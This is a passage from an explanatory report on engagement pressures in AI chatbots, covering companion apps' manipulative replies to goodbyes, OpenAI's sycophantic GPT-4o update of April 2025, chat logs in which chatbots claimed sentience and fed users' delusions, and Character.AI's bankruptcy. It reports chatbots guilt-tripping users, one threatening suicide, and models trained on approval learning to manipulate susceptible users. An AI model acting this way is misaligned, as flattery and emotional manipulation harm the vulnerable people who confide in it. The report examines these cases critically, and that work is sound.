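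This kind of analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers assigned Jessie's replies at random but not the participants' feelings, which participants rated only after the conversation ended. The second experiment gives a firmer comparison. Average curiosity was about 68 on a 100-point scale after the fear-of-missing-out line and 50 to 52 after the friendly farewell, while enjoyment was about the same in both groups.

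Curiosity still seems to explain only a small part of the effect. In the second experiment it accounted for an estimated 0.3 extra messages and 6 or 7 extra seconds, far less than the total increase in the first experiment. Politeness, which the questionnaires did not measure, may be another reason. The researchers read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which the participant wrote again after Jessie's reply. About 75% of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less polite, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?"

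Much of the extra activity was therefore people trying to leave a second time. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, their considered selves already wanted to stop. Most participants lost a minute or less, and the experiments did not measure wellbeing or follow anyone over time. The participants were also paid adults who were new to the chatbot.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied people with much stronger attachments. They interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom shared parts of their chat histories. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. Another tried to end a relationship with a character on Character.AI, which responded by threatening to kill itself. She said this frightened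 her, and that she was afraid to try such a relationship again. The interviews show that a companion's response to a goodbye can do more harm than wasting a user's time, but they can't show how common such experiences are, because the researchers recruited partly from people who had posted publicly about their companions.

Companion use doesn't necessarily become a habit, though. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The trial didn't test manipulative goodbyes.

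### What the replies could cost the company

After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". One compared it to a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide. These reactions led De Freitas and colleagues to run a third experiment, on the risks for companies.

In one experiment, 1,137 people saw a short exchange on an invented app, Companiona. A user said goodbye, and the companion answered either with one of the five manipulative lines or with "Okay. That's all for now". Participants then gave ratings on 100-point scales.

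| Companion's reply | Intention to stop using the app | Negative word of mouth | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (control) | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 66* | 16 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 60* | 52* | 61 | 20 |
| Emotional neglect | 70* | 62* | 76* | 31* |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 74* | 67* | 76* | 37* |

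An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the neutral reply. The last two columns record the opinions of ordinary people, not a legal assessment. All four measures concern an imagined app, and people who say they would leave don't always do so.

Restraint and emotional neglect appeared risky for companies on every measure. Appeals to fear of missing out had kept people chatting longest in the first experiment, yet they did not significantly raise any of these risks. A company that compared tactics by extra use and complaints would therefore keep this tactic and drop the cruder ones. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at recognising it as manipulation. Participants did, however, rate the line as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Recognising the tactic may weaken it, since people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to keep chatting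 out of curiosity, according to the HBS AI Institute announcement.

### Whether anyone intended it

De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" the social convention of saying goodbye. Their evidence shows what the apps sent and how such messages affect people, but not why the apps sent them. The paper leaves open whether the behaviour comes from the company's instructions, optimization or an unplanned effect of training, and whether the designers know how common it is.

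The companies have a financial motive to keep users from leaving. A goodbye signals that the user is about to go, and De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025) that the maker of an app that earns money from engagement would be tempted to use that signal. Chen and Hiniker also start from the profit motive and describe the companions as designed to retain users. But they interviewed users, not developers, so they can't establish what the developers intended.

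A model could produce the same lines by imitation. Lovers in fiction often plead with each other not to leave, and Chai had trained its early chatbot on novels. Users also write many of the characters. A user created the one that threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have been part of the role. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants used ChatGPT as his companion. When he said he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so a chatbot can evidently be clingy without being built for companionship, though OpenAI also has reasons to want users to return.

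The differences between apps don't show whether engagement optimization was the main cause either. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, even though it had openly selected and trained replies to keep conversations going. That might count against engagement optimization as the main cause, but Chai's training may have favoured other ways of holding attention, such as a twist in the story. The researchers also reached Chai through a programming interface rather than the app, and if that route bypassed the selection among candidate replies, the audit would have missed its effect. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates, but that may be because their characters were more possessive.

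Internal records could separate these explanations. The quickest check would be to read the hidden instructions. A line telling characters to discourage users from leaving would be direct evidence of intent, particularly if the company had added it to characters that users wrote. If there is no such line, the company could send the same goodbyes to each successive version of its model, keeping the characters the same. If the original model tried to keep the user from leaving in 55 of 100 cases and the finished product did so in 59, imitation would explain most of the behaviour. If the rate rose from 5 to 59 after training on conversation length, the training would be responsible, even if nobody had asked for characters that make users feel guilty or restrain them. The company could also check whether its reward model scores "Please don't leave" higher than a simple good night in the same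 conversation.

Those tests would show where the behaviour came from, but not whether anyone chose to keep it. Evidence of that would come from records of A/B tests of replies to goodbyes, complaints that reached the staff, and decisions made afterwards. A company might discover clingy replies that it never planned, see that they lengthen sessions, and leave them in place for that reason. Neither Harvard Gazette nor Karpas includes a response from any of the five companies.

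## GPT-4o: the flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and made it so flattering that the company withdrew the change within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that when one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". Their article, first published in The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

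Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance by tailoring answers to appeal to the people who rate them instead of improving the answers. On 29 April, when some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

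### How approval entered the training

OpenAI first trains a chatbot on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

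Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the other signals give a frank reply to the cafe question 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If $w$ is the thumbs' share of the total reward, the scores are

$$\text{frank} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w$$

The flattering reply wins once $w$ exceeds one third. Below that, training still favours the frank reply, even though users like it less.

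OpenAI had a reasonable case for using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people rate an answer when they get it. A user whose business plan is called brilliant can approve of the answer immediately, but may need a year to find out that the plan wasn't brilliant.

OpenAI has not published how it weighted its reward signals, or a test that removed one change at a time, so it's hard to say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

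### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Meanwhile, the company's expert testers tried the model by hand. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI relied on the numbers rather than these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

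Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful for A/B testing. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. By then, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI.

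OpenAI's account does not mention return visits in connection with this update, but it lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, so the two accounts are compatible. If both are right, approval influenced the training, and engagement influenced the choice between finished models. Chai's system chose one reply out of four by predicting whether the user would continue, while OpenAI was choosing one model out of a handful, with return visits among the test results it had. If a company repeatedly keeps the version people return to most, its models will drift towards whatever brings people back, even if training never rewards a return. The reporting documents only one such choice.

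The release reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints began right away. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering, and this was one of them. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an even earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when GPT-5 replaced it. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results look good.

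### Does agreement bring people back?

Sycophancy could make conversations longer or more frequent even if nobody aims for that. Training on users' immediate approval rewards agreement, people return to a chatbot that agrees with them, and the company keeps the version with more return visits. Good evidence supports the first step, both from OpenAI's own diagnosis and from an earlier experiment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

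An A/B test would easily miss a problem of that kind. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 100,000 people, that would be 70 people. So few users could not noticeably change the average rating, and if they came back more often than others, that would count in the new model's favour.

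It is less certain that agreement brings people back. HH did better on return visits, but it also had a different memory and newer data, so flattery may not have been the reason.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, isolated sycophancy in an experiment with 1,510 American adults. Participants considered decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, and said which way they were leaning. Each then randomly received no chatbot, an ordinary one, or the same one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The instructions raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that favored the participant's side from 62% to 77%.

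Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again for a later task. The last difference is only marginally significant. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no rise in sycophancy since 2024. One would expect a rise if competition were increasingly rewarding sycophancy.

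Sycophancy also didn't always distort decisions. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the ordinary chatbot than without one, even though it favoured each participant's side. It apparently still told them things they hadn't considered. Most of that benefit disappeared with the more sycophantic version.

These results are evidence against the idea that more flattery always increases demand. They also fit the public reaction to HH, since many users found it absurd. But the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, so people may like a moderate amount of flattery and dislike more. The conversations also lasted at most four minutes and were about set tasks. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night for months may respond to validation quite differently. The experiment also did not measure whether people came back the next day.

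### What OpenAI was aiming for

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it did not measure success by time spent in ChatGPT, and that less time was often a sign that the product had worked. It also introduced pop-up messages that suggest a break during long sessions. The reporting on HH does not contradict this, because it concerns how often people returned, which OpenAI says it tracks. The company regards return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But some people whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged came back daily, for many hours a day, and by this measure they look like its most satisfied users.

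Two months after that statement, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. According to four employees, the message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Daily active users are the people who use a product on a given day. A company can gain more of them by attracting new people, adding useful features or making the chatbot harder to stay away from, and growth from any of these would count toward the target. ChatGPT did not yet carry advertising, but OpenAI needed growth to justify its valuation and to sell subscriptions.

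The Times article shows that OpenAI's managers watched return rates, set a target for daily use and released a version that did well on return visits over their testers' objections. It doesn't show that return visits were part of any training reward. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* goes further than the article when it interprets it as suggesting that OpenAI "systematically optimized" ChatGPT for maximum retention. The Decoder also relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices in millions of side-by-side comparisons of answers, so users' approval was shaping the model through more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

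Plaintiffs make stronger claims about intent. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to "maximize engagement", and quotes the company's admission that the model's responses had become overly supportive. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a similar allegation in the case of a user who died by suicide. The admission is good evidence of sycophancy, but OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to short-term feedback, not to a wish for longer chats.

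In October 2026 eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust and then abused that trust. OpenAI replied that its protections for young people exceed those of many competitors. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The suits are therefore not eight independent findings. The A/B results for HH and the records of the decision to release it would be much better evidence than any of the complaints.

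### Conversations that fed delusions

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the content of such conversations. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, some found through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organization. GPT-4o accounts for about 81% of the material for which the model is known. The April update, HH, was available for only a few days, so the study is about GPT-4o in general.

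The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient" or "the user expresses suicidal thoughts". Google's Gemini 3 Flash then checked every message against the codes that applied to it. In a sample of 560 judgements, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. It matched the majority in 19 of 20 cases on whether the chatbot expressed romantic interest, but in only 11 of 20 on whether the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

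In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed or implied several times that it was sentient. Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot in at least five messages. It often expressed romantic interest in return, and one user began planning a wedding with a character it was playing. Other users believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or a new branch of mathematics.

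To see which messages went with long conversations, Moore and colleagues ran a separate regression for each code:

$$\log(\text{messages remaining}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 f + \varepsilon$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the message has the code and 0 if it doesn't, and $f$ is the fraction of the conversation already completed. $e^{\beta_1}$ estimates the ratio of the number of messages that follow a coded message to the number that follow an uncoded one at the same relative position. The estimate was more than 2 for romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, and more than 1.5 for the chatbot's claims of sentience.

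The regression doesn't establish that romance kept people talking, because it would give the same result if romance had no such effect. Take a conversation of 1,000 messages with romance throughout and one of 400 with none. At the halfway point, 500 messages remain in the first and 200 in the second, a ratio of 2.5. At three quarters, 250 and 100 remain, and the ratio is still 2.5. Comparing messages at the same relative position therefore mostly compares the total lengths of the conversations. Romance may have lengthened them, long conversations may have given romance more time to develop, or the users who wanted a romance may have been the ones who liked to talk for hours. Comparing each user's romantic conversations with the same user's other conversations would have ruled out the last explanation, but the regression doesn't do this.

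One participant also contributed 31% of all messages, and three contributed more than half. The researchers adjusted their margins of error for this, but the sample is still only 19 people. All of them had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The study has no comparison group of people who had romantic or flattering conversations and came to no harm, so it can't show how often such conversations end badly. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations, but they write in their conclusion that relationship themes "promoted" extremely long conversations.

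An experiment could give better evidence about the cause. A company could randomly give some users a model that declines to claim feelings or return declarations of love, then compare them with other users on how long they talk and how they are doing a month later.

### The trial with MIT

OpenAI had already run one study of ChatGPT's emotional effects with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For a month in late 2024, 981 participants used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Separately, they surveyed more than 4,000 existing users.

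The researchers had worried about the new, more humanlike voice, but voice made no difference overall, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This resembles the pattern in the chat logs and has a similar weakness. The researchers assigned how people talked to ChatGPT, not how much, so lonely people may simply have used it more. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes the link between long daily use and worse outcomes as a correlation, and adds that people with a stronger tendency towards attachment were more likely to have negative effects. All 981 participants used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it.

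The study gave the safety researchers the idea of reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. They published the findings in March 2025, a month before the flattering update, but three employees told the Times that some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. The reminders did not appear until August. The doubts were partly fair, but a reminder that users can dismiss with one click is a minor precaution that hardly needs conclusive proof.

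### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026. OpenAI officially cited declining traffic, but according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder, officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was hard to contain. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which called for "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT-4o". One user, Brandon Estrella, said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

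OpenAI said only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chatted with GPT-4o each day. That could be hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure understates the model's appeal because only subscribers could use it by then.

The protests are evidence that many people valued GPT-4o on reflection and not just while it was flattering them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, signing a petition looks more like a choice by the considered self than by the impulsive one. But someone who had become dependent on GPT-4o would protest too. A researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the campaign to keep it. The other posts may have come from users who preferred its style or found it better for their work.

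Petitioners, like the people who gave Moore and colleagues their logs, came forward because their experience had been unusually strong, so their accounts can't show how GPT-4o affected a typical user. OpenAI could have learned more when it replaced the model by moving randomly chosen users to GPT-5 a few months before the rest and asking users of each model how they were sleeping, working and getting on with other people.

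## Character.AI: heavy use that cost more than it earned

Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The next day its chief executive, Colin Adams, filed a sworn declaration on the company's finances. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes the declaration. Adams wrote that the app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

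Adams also works for the company's proposed financial adviser and took over after Disney hired the previous chief executive. His declaration supports a quick sale, so he had a reason to describe the business as unable to continue. But he made the declaration under oath, and it lets readers compare what an hour of conversation earned with what it cost, which few chatbot companies make possible.

### The accounts

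The computing figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which took them from the news site 404 Media's report on the declaration. The 2025 revenue figure, an annualized $30 million as of August, comes from PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

| Period | Compute per month | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million from subscriptions in January |
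| 2025 | $10 million | About $2.5 million in August |
| January to August 2026 | $7 million on average ($56.1 million in total) | $5.3 million in August, the peak |

In August 2026, subscriptions brought in $2.8 million and advertising $2.5 million. These were all of the revenue, so the in-app purchases the company introduced early that year either earned very little or are counted in one of those figures.

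Compute costs include developing models as well as running them. Character.AI used to develop its own models, which takes a lot of computing, but later switched to adapting models that other companies had published. Some of the fall since 2024 therefore probably comes from giving up that work rather than from cheaper conversations.

### What an hour of chat earned and cost

In a January complaint against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) said it had over 20 million monthly users. For 20 million users, the 2025 compute bill comes to 50 cents per user per month, and the peak monthly revenue of $5.3 million comes to about 27 cents. This comparison understates the 2025 shortfall, because the peak revenue is from August 2026. At the August 2025 rate, revenue was only 12 or 13 cents per user.

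Based on the 12 million users in Adams's declaration, compute cost averaged 58 cents per user in 2026, and revenue in August was 44 cents per user. The gap had narrowed only because revenue per user had risen. Compute cost per user had also risen, even though a technical change in January 2026 halved the cost of each token, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. The users who left may have used the service less than those who stayed, or the two user counts may not be comparable.

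Longer use raises both compute and advertising revenue, but not the subscription fee. The monthly balance per user, before salaries and all other expenses, is

$$\text{balance} = s + ah - ch$$

where $h$ is the number of hours a user spends on the app in a month, $a$ is advertising revenue per hour, $c$ is compute per hour, and $s$ is subscription revenue averaged over all users, including those who pay nothing. Two hours a day is about 60 hours a month, or 720 million hours for 12 million users. Dividing the 2026 figures by those hours gives 0.97 cents for $c$ and 0.35 cents for $a$, and $s$ comes to 23.3 cents. The cost is close to one the company gave in June 2024, when it claimed to spend less than a cent on an hour of conversation, as 404 Media reported.

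| Average use per user | Subscriptions | Advertising | Compute | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour a day | 23.3¢ | 10.4¢ | 29.2¢ | +4.5¢ |
| 2 hours a day (actual) | 23.3¢ | 20.8¢ | 58.4¢ | −14.3¢ |
| 4 hours a day | 23.3¢ | 41.7¢ | 116.9¢ | −51.9¢ |

If people had used the app half as much and subscribed at the same rate, revenue would have covered the cost of computing. The break-even point is about 74 minutes of use a day.

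The total hours are uncertain because the 120 minutes may be an average over only the days when people opened the app. If so, the total is lower, and compute cost and advertising revenue per hour are both higher. Either way, advertising brought in about 36 cents for every dollar of compute. An extra hour from a free user therefore lost money unless less than 36% of the compute bill depended on how much people chatted, which seems unlikely for a service answering more than a billion queries a day.

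The table also holds the number of subscriptions fixed, although people who spend more time on an app are probably more likely to pay for it. A subscription cost $9.99 a month, enough to cover the shortfall on about 1,600 hours of free use. Longer use would have broken even if every 1,600 extra hours had led to one more month's subscription, but on average the company sold one for every 2,600 hours.

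Subscribers were profitable on these figures. At 0.97 cents an hour, a subscriber would have to chat for more than 1,000 hours to use up the monthly fee, and a month has only about 730. Character.AI lost money on its free users, and it lost the most on those who talked longest. Caswell reported a different problem at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the heaviest subscribers use far more computing than they pay for.

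De Freitas and colleagues found that the app answered about a quarter of goodbyes with manipulative replies. When such a reply kept a free user chatting, it would therefore usually have cost the company money. For a while, though, investors valued long use for other reasons. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz led a funding round that valued the company at $1 billion. Sarah Wang, a partner at the firm, praised companies that could connect user engagement back to their models in a "magical data feedback loop", according to Futurism. Her comment is evidence of what an investor hoped for, but not of how Character.AI trained its models.

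### How the company responded

Adams's declaration lists several ways the company cut costs and raised revenue. The company also restricted free accounts and limited minors' use of the app.

| Step | When | Rewards longer use? | Reduces what users receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper processors | Not dated | No | Not necessarily |
| Adapted open-weight models instead of its own | After 2024 | No | Yes, if the replies are worse |
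| Staff cuts | Not dated | No | Only indirectly |
| Advertising in the app | From mid-2025 | Yes | Yes, through interruptions |
| No open-ended chat for under-18s | From October 2025 | No | Yes, for minors |
| In-app purchases | Early 2026 | Yes, for users who spend | Depends on what was free before |
| Daily limits on free accounts | From March 2026 | No | Yes |
| One free chat style instead of many | April and May 2026 | No | Yes |

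An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that other companies can run and adapt it. Adapting one costs much less than building a model from scratch. The switch can make replies worse, but not necessarily, because the best open model of 2026 may well be better than anything a small company could have built itself.

Advertising reduced the loss on each hour of use but did not make it profitable. The company therefore had reasons to show more ads per hour and to reduce the hours that free users could consume, and it did both. According to Robo Rhythms' *Every Change in the Character AI New Update Is a Cost Cut*, the company began in March 2026 to limit swipes, which users make to get another version of a reply. A swipe costs about as much to generate as an ordinary reply but adds little time in which to show ads, so limiting swipes was a natural way to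 save money. The blog reports a limit of 400 swipes, which the company extended to more regions in June.

The blog's evidence doesn't fully support its title. The company ended open-ended chat for minors in stages, starting with a limit of two hours a day, after pressure from regulators, parents and safety experts. This probably saved money if teenagers used the app heavily and seldom paid, but the accusations against the company are enough to explain the restriction. Also, a minor who loses access to a harmful conversation has not necessarily lost anything of value.

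The company itself gave a financial reason for the other limits. In April 2026 Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, conceded that age restrictions, usage limits and additional ads "have been frustrating" but said they kept the app free for millions of people, as quoted in Robo Rhythms' *Character AI Wants the Roleplayers Gone in 2026*. In June the company reworded its notices about usage limits. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) found that one version no longer included the amount of use that had triggered the limit. The limits stayed the same, but users who saw that version would find it harder to notice if the company tightened them later.

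### What users said about the replies

On 28 April 2026 Character.AI introduced a new chat style, PipSqueak 2, and announced that it would retire the older ones. The company promised better memory and more consistent characters. According to PiunikaWeb, users complained that characters forgot things, repeated themselves, merely paraphrased what the user had written and described everything too dramatically. A Reddit post criticising the change received more than 1,000 upvotes.

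Company employees opened a feedback thread, which drew about 1,000 comments. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes them as almost entirely negative. One user told the site that the new model narrated action but often didn't take part in the dialogue. One of the most popular posts in the main Reddit forum was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess". By mid-May the company had revised PipSqueak 2, and PiunikaWeb reported a better reception. Users still complained about bland writing and romance in scenes that didn't call for it.

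As with the protests over GPT-4o, the people who complained may not be typical users. Similar complaints had appeared in June 2024, two years before PipSqueak 2. One user said her characters remembered only the last message or two and kept saying they would do things but never did them. Safety filters could also explain part of the change, because they can make a character evasive even on an expensive model.

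How the company treated paying users is better evidence that money played a part. After removing an older style called Soft Launch, the company temporarily brought it back for subscribers only. If it had retired Soft Launch because the replies were unsafe or poor, it would have had little reason to sell access to it. The company may have wanted to save computing on free accounts, sell more subscriptions, or both. Its decision does not show that PipSqueak 2 wrote worse replies, which the company could have tested with side-by-side comparisons like Chai's.

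It is harder to judge whether users were worse off overall. Someone whose favourite character changed style in the middle of a long story clearly lost something they valued. The person who was "no longer addicted" may have gained from a worse product, which is possible in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The declaration has no information on whether people enjoyed their two hours a day or had trouble stopping.

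### Why the company failed

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In his declaration, he put more weight on costs, saying that the technology was expensive to operate and that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times".

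Computing made up 45% of costs, according to Rijo's account of the declaration. If that share applies to January to August 2026, total costs were about $125 million. Subtracting computing and the $19.7 million spent on salaries and benefits leaves roughly $49 million, or $6 million a month, for everything else, including marketing and lawyers.

If computing had been free, the company would have saved about $7 million a month but still lost $1 million to $2 million a month at August's rate. If it had instead spent nothing on lawyers, it would have saved at most $6 million a month and still lost at least $2 million. Neither computing nor litigation costs alone can therefore explain the losses. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company itself described its business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

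Character.AI was earning little from subscriptions months before the lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user, drew wide attention to the company. Subscriptions earned $0.6 million in January 2024, and computing cost $13.8 million a month that year.

Users' reluctance to pay explains more. Subscription revenue in August 2026 corresponds to about 280,000 subscribers at $9.99 each, or 2.3% of monthly users. Covering the remaining loss with subscriptions alone would have taken about 1.1 million subscribers, four times as many. People do pay for companions elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts the mobile revenue of companion apps at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times that of the same quarter in 2023. At its August rate, Character.AI would have earned about $8 million a quarter from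 subscriptions.

But a chatbot company can survive on low revenue per user. According to Sacra, Chai earns about $40 million a year from more than 10 million users. That is at most 33 cents per user a month, less than Character.AI earned in August 2026. Sacra attributes Chai's position partly to its smaller models. The comparison is rough, since Sacra's figure may not count monthly users and Chai's profits are unknown, but it suggests that Character.AI's problem was low revenue combined with expensive conversations.

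Lawsuits and regulation may have affected Character.AI's funding more than its monthly bills. Because the company lost money every month, it depended on investors, and according to Rijo the lawsuits and regulators scared them away. *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company still had $59.4 million in cash, enough to cover about seven months of losses at the August rate. It filed before the money ran out, perhaps because it saw no prospect of raising more and faced claims of unknown size. It had already settled several lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm and suicide in January.

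The restrictions on minors probably cost Character.AI less. Minors held about 2.1 million of its roughly 21 million American accounts, or 10%. However, this count excludes minors who gave a false age, and teenagers may have used the app more than adults did.

Google had also weakened the company before most of this happened. It hired the founders and licensed the technology (McKim, 2026, *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*). Without its founders, Character.AI was less able to build cheaper models of its own and less attractive to new investors. Many employees later left because they doubted the company would survive.

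### The sale

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the bidding for the app at Character.AI's auction on 1 December 2026. The LLC was registered on 13 November and backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the backer's identity secret until a judge made disclosure a condition of the bid.

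News reports give two prices for Character.AI. The buyer offered $24.7 million in cash, and non-cash items bring the total to more than $32 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The non-cash part must be worth at least $7.3 million. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives only the larger figure and refers to "cash and other valuable consideration". Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) reports that the same bidder's opening offer was $10 million in cash plus assumed liabilities, so the non-cash part may consist largely of debts that the buyer takes over.

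Neither figure includes the $20 million Disney offered for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. Faisal reports that the licence covers code for training and safety but not the finished models or users' data.

Users' conversations go to Smirks and Pangs with the app, so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. Attorneys general from 42 states objected to the transfer of such private material. The company has said that the sale will exclude minors' accounts and the data attached to them. Both deals need the court's approval. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both sales around the end of the month.

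*Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the buyer also gets the accounts with advertising networks and 58 contracts for servers and other infrastructure. The buyer may have far fewer salaries to pay, since Disney hired most of the staff. But even August's record revenue would not have covered the average monthly compute bill for 2026, so the new owner will have to earn more from each hour of conversation or provide fewer free hours.

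## ChatGPT's free tier: a cheaper default model, then advertising

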